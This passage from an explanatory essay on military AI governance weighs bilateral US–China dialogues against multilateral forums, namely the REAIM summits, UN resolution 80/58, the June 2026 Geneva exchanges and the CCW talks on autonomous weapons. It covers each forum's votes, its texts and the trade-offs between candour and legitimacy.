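There is evidence for the charge of stalling. The Geneva meeting did not lead to a second, the nuclear dialogue ran for 15 years without reaching its goal, and there is no public record of the round due in November 2026. A government that expects to catch up in military AI would benefit from slow talks, especially if its rival delayed other measures to keep the talks friendly.

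But the United States has not held back much for the sake of the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The summit went ahead anyway. The charge also assumes that Washington is the side asking for safeguards. Xi publicly called for them in September and November 2026, while Trump warned against curbs. Sceptics can reply that safeguards would suit China because they would slow the United States, which is ahead in AI. If so, a dialogue should at least reveal it, because Chinese officials would welcome limits on American companies and avoid limits on their own forces.

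Sceptics have a stronger case when they warn of false reassurance. Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding includes any means of verification. A leader who believed that the other side had put humans in charge might respond less cautiously to a warning, or spend less on protecting early-warning networks. At the Shanghai meeting in March 2024, Chinese participants assured the Americans that China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan, because it was convinced that it could win a conventional war there. Nobody could safely rely on that promise. The participants may have been sincere, but they could not bind their leaders, and a leader who was losing such a war might reconsider.

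The usual reply is that officials should treat such statements as information about what the other government is willing to say, and plan their defences as if the promise might fail. The Heritage Foundation, which doubts that talks will resolve the main conflicts, expects future engagement to include "testing commitments". An understanding on military AI can help with such tests. If American officials ask how Chinese forces apply the Shenzhen principle and get no answer for a year, they will have learned something. This works only if officials remain cautious about the promise, and a president who has announced a success may not want to hear that it has little substance.

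There is no public evidence that Washington offered Beijing chips in return for talks on AI safety, though sceptics can point to the trade measures surrounding the 2026 summits. DigiChina's forum notes that the United States had eased some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while China suspended its own controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. Beijing could conclude that friendly talks bring better chips, but these measures were part of a wider truce in which both countries made concessions. According to Bessent, Chinese companies were ordering few H200s by November anyway.

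The risk of rewarding a government merely for attending is greater in official talks than in unofficial ones. A summit gives a leader prestige, and cancelling one is a form of pressure, as China showed when it suspended the arms-control talks over Taiwan. A meeting of scholars in Munich offers little prestige, and such meetings can continue when neither government wants to be seen with the other, provided that Chinese participants are still allowed to travel. Sceptics might ask whether meetings too unimportant to cancel are worth holding. Supporters could answer them better if they could name a decision that an official in either capital made differently because of something an expert had said.

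## Talks among many countries

Only Americans and Chinese take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and in the official talks that began in 2026. Dozens of other countries buy or build military AI, and an accident between the United States and China could kill people in other countries. Larger meetings let these countries present their own views, but it has been difficult to keep the strongest military powers involved.

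This is partly because of how the meetings make decisions. At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each government chooses whether to endorse a text. The UN General Assembly votes, so a majority can pass a resolution that a great power opposes, but the majority cannot make that power comply. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

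### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea lead REAIM, whose summits bring government delegations together with companies, academics and campaign groups. The summits have produced three texts so far, none of them legally binding. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the support for each.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
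| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña in February 2026 signed a joint declaration on military AI that day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list of signatories has since grown to 45, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). It includes Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which lie close to waters where American and Chinese forces meet. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

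The text contains 20 principles. Governments affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. They also agree to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", so each government decides for itself how to balance transparency against security.

RSIS finds that the A Coruña text includes two of the five core expert recommendations that the Global Commission on REAIM had published in September 2025. States agreed to ground their use of AI in ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life, both of which each state could do at home. They left out the recommendations that would have cost money or created a new legal limit, namely a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network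 of experts, and a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control.

RSIS thinks the nuclear omission was predictable, because nuclear-armed states don't want others to set conditions on their arsenals. Yet Biden and Xi had accepted the same principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, in Lima in 2024. Their agreement was a single sentence, not a treaty, and it gave no third country the right to ask how they were applying it.

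### Why the United States and China stayed out

Neither government's reasons are entirely clear. The timing suggests that the American decision had more to do with a change of policy in Washington than with anything in the A Coruña text. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM documents and voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that it voted against the follow-up resolution in 2025. Three months later, it declined to endorse the A Coruña text. During the 2025 negotiations, American diplomats repeated that they did not want to over-regulate AI or take part in governing it through the UN, according to Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026). Dawn reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries at A Coruña hesitant to sign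 joint agreements.

China had already declined to endorse the Seoul text, so a change in Washington cannot explain its position. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegate at A Coruña promised openness, practical cooperation and a contribution to global governance. Perhaps the texts had become too specific for China. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told reporters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This explanation is only an inference, but it would fit the Chinese preference for ambiguity that Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson found.

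The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the general problem as a "prisoner's dilemma". Suppose two rivals each gain 3 if both restrain their military AI and 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by refusing restraint, whatever the other chooses, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Signatures from 45 other countries do little to change those payoffs for Washington and Beijing. The signatures might change them indirectly, for example if allies refused to operate beside poorly tested systems.

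In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe both powers as increasingly detached from REAIM, "at least for the moment". RSIS thinks the summits can remain relevant without the two powers, because middle powers started them and can keep them going. It is more concerned that support fell among other countries. The A Coruña summit ended without a plan for a fourth summit.

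### Resolution 80/58

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted their resolution 80/58, on military AI and international peace and security, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China is on neither list, so it either voted in favour or was one of the 16 members that did not vote.

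On the same day, the Assembly passed a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The resolution went further than their promise by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, which would include the warning software that the Lima statement left out. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which implies that China abstained.

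Unlike private dialogues, these votes create a public record of where each government stopped agreeing. The record doesn't show whether a government objected to one word, the forum or the whole idea.

Resolution 80/58 set up three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva, open to every UN member as well as companies, academics and campaign groups. It required only a factual summary afterwards, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry who wrote the Small Wars Journal article in a personal capacity, recounts how the plan became so modest. Some delegations wanted an assurance that the meetings would not affect their future positions. One wanted them to have no official status, and somebody suggested a series of webinars. The sponsors settled on "exchanges" because the word was broad enough for most delegations. Russia and the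 United States still voted against the resolution.

### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists 13 sessions totalling 18 hours. Three covered the life of an AI system, from design and testing through use in the field to sale and disposal. Others dealt with terminology, current trends, help for states with less expertise, proposed rules and next steps. A single 90-minute session covered nuclear, cyber, chemical and biological risks.

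Outside experts introduced many of the sessions, and some of them also take part in the small dialogues. Xiao Qian, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, was on the agenda to open the discussion of terminology with Kerstin Vignard of Johns Hopkins University. Their session was about how differences in terms hinder confidence-building, the problem the two glossaries address. Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian participant in INHR's dialogue, had a slot in the session on trends. Experts can therefore carry ideas from a small meeting to a large one, even when their governments do not.

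Company speakers on the agenda included Michael Karimian of Microsoft on design and testing, Arif Furkan Mendi of the Turkish defence firm HAVELSAN on trends, and Rahul Singh of ideaForge, an Indian drone maker, on buying and using systems. Their inclusion partly addresses Xu and Sun's complaint that small dialogues have too few engineers. But another session was for industry to "showcase" AI that strengthens peace and security, and a company showing its products to possible customers has little reason to describe how they fail.

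Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend the talks. The countries that attended disagreed about what to do. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Many participants warned that AI could cause unintended escalation by leaving less time for human judgment, so they agreed with much of what American and Chinese experts had concluded in private.

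The delegates had not agreed on what "AI in the military domain" means, either. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), by campaigners who took part, says that the discussion began with that question and left more questions open than it settled. The campaigners also objected that delegates treated military AI as largely separate from civilian AI. That separation is awkward in practice, since Maven reportedly ran a commercial language model during the Iran war.

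Participants largely agreed to keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador proposed that states use the following months to prepare steps for the General Assembly's autumn session. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, then took up autonomous weapons again, and 163 states backed a resolution on them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is less clear what the committee decided about a successor to the June exchanges.

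### Two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons are much older. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. This removed an old obstacle, since the American and Chinese definitions had differed widely.

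In November, the member states met in Geneva for a week to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words.

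The talks finished after four in the morning on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the result as two years to suggest regulations that could be legally binding or optional. Campaigners called the agreement watered down. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, answered that it showed diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that favoured new law thought it "could have been much worse".

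Even a strong accord on autonomous weapons would address only some of the risks of military AI. It would probably not cover decision-support systems like Maven or the defensive cyber software in the earlier example, which fired no weapons.

Some observers want to move the negotiations out of the consensus process so that no single country could block them. One precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which a group of willing states negotiated and most of the world joined. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and by late 2025 several European members were planning to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might discourage other countries from buying them, but it would do little about the risks of an encounter between American and Chinese drones.

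### Small and large formats compared

| | Small dialogue between rivals | Large meeting of states |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Participants can try out an idea without committing anyone, though some still read prepared statements | Delegates speak for their governments in front of rivals, allies and campaigners |
| Technical depth | A group can spend years on a few dozen terms, or a day on one accident | The June exchanges had one hour for terminology, but heard from more companies |
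| Legitimacy | The experts represent nobody and the organiser chooses them | A vote or a list of signatures shows which governments agree |
| Presence of the forces that meet | Both sides of one rivalry | Every rivalry in principle, but the United States missed the June exchanges |

The difference in candour is partly a matter of numbers. Suppose that each person in a room has a 1 percent chance of repeating a sensitive remark to a reporter. With 30 people, the chance that at least one of them does so is

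1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

and with 200 people it is about 87 percent. The UN tried to reduce this problem in June. Ong notes that its informal meetings are not usually televised and leave no public transcript. But a delegate who admitted that a weapon had failed would still have told every other delegation in the hall, including those of countries thinking of buying it.

A shortage of time also limits technical depth. The agenda allowed three minutes for each opening statement. If all 193 UN members had used theirs, the statements would have taken more than nine and a half hours, over half of the meeting. Ong adds that governments tend to send diplomats and lawyers to the UN. A diplomat can endorse "robust testing" without knowing who in the army would have to sign the test report. Ong argues that defence officials must attend as well, because they set the policies and their forces use the systems.

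Legitimacy affects whether a rule works. If the United States and China agreed that their drone boats would broadcast a signal when operators lost control, the signal would help only crews that recognised it. The South China Sea is full of fishing boats, merchant ships and coastguard vessels from other countries, whose crews might not. If Turkish or Indian companies sold drone boats that ignored the rule, a Chinese captain who met one would have to guess how it would behave.

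The record favours small dialogues between the United States and China, but these leave out other pairs of rivals. No US–China agreement would give India and Pakistan a warning channel, and of the two, only Pakistan has endorsed the A Coruña text. Russia took part in the June exchanges and takes part in the talks on autonomous weapons, but it is not included in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In the autonomous weapons talks, Russia has mostly resisted proposals, but its delegates at least hear them and have to answer them.

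### The view from outside the rivalry

If the stray drone boat in the earlier sample message were heading for a Philippine coastguard ship instead of a rival navy's, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily carry the warning to Manila. If the server that relayed the radar data were in Singapore, the Singaporean company running it could explain the fault, but neither navy would think to call the company.

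Countries in this position want to know what the two powers have agreed, and they want rules that also protect their own ships and networks. UNIDIR held regional consultations in 2025 to hear such concerns, and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises them. Many states also lack the staff to judge what they are buying. One of the June sessions dealt with this gap, and the agenda listed a technical lead from Kenya's defence ministry. A navy that cannot test its own targeting software may cause an accident, possibly one involving a larger power.

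The usual reply is that the United States and China speak more freely when nobody else is listening, and that everyone benefits if they avoid a war. The events of 2026 give this some support. The United States stayed away from Geneva in June and agreed to a dialogue with China in September. Both countries had also accepted a principle in Lima that neither would vote for in broader form at the UN. But these cases show a preference for bilateral deals, which doesn't necessarily mean that the two countries speak more freely in private. A great power may prefer bilateral talks because it has more influence there, or because fewer others can hold it to what it said.

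Ong suggests a middle course, in which defence ministries use major defence conferences to work on practical matters such as testing. At one such conference, the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, countries launched guiding principles on protecting undersea infrastructure in May 2026, a year after they began discussing the subject there. Defence officials may prefer such conferences to the UN, where talks have traditionally aimed to restrict weapons. However, Ong's suggestion is for "like-minded" countries, and accidents are most likely between countries that are not like-minded.

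Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the June exchanges could be the start of a single permanent forum that brings the scattered talks together. They expect this to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to make rules jointly. They write in Just Security that states with strong armed forces have seen how well AI works in battle and are wary of limits on it. A single forum would also let a reluctant power obstruct the talks in one place instead of several.

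Rules at sea have spread from small groups of countries to large ones and vice versa. Britain followed the US–Soviet agreement of 1972 with a similar one with Moscow in 1986, while the US–China memorandum of 2014 drew on a code that many navies had adopted. Washington and Beijing could publish the message form for the AI incident channel, without the messages, so that Manila or Tokyo could use it too. They could also agree in advance to copy any warning to a third country whose ships or networks were in danger. They would then give up some control over who learned of a fault, and each would probably want to exclude certain details, such as whether the stray boat was armed.
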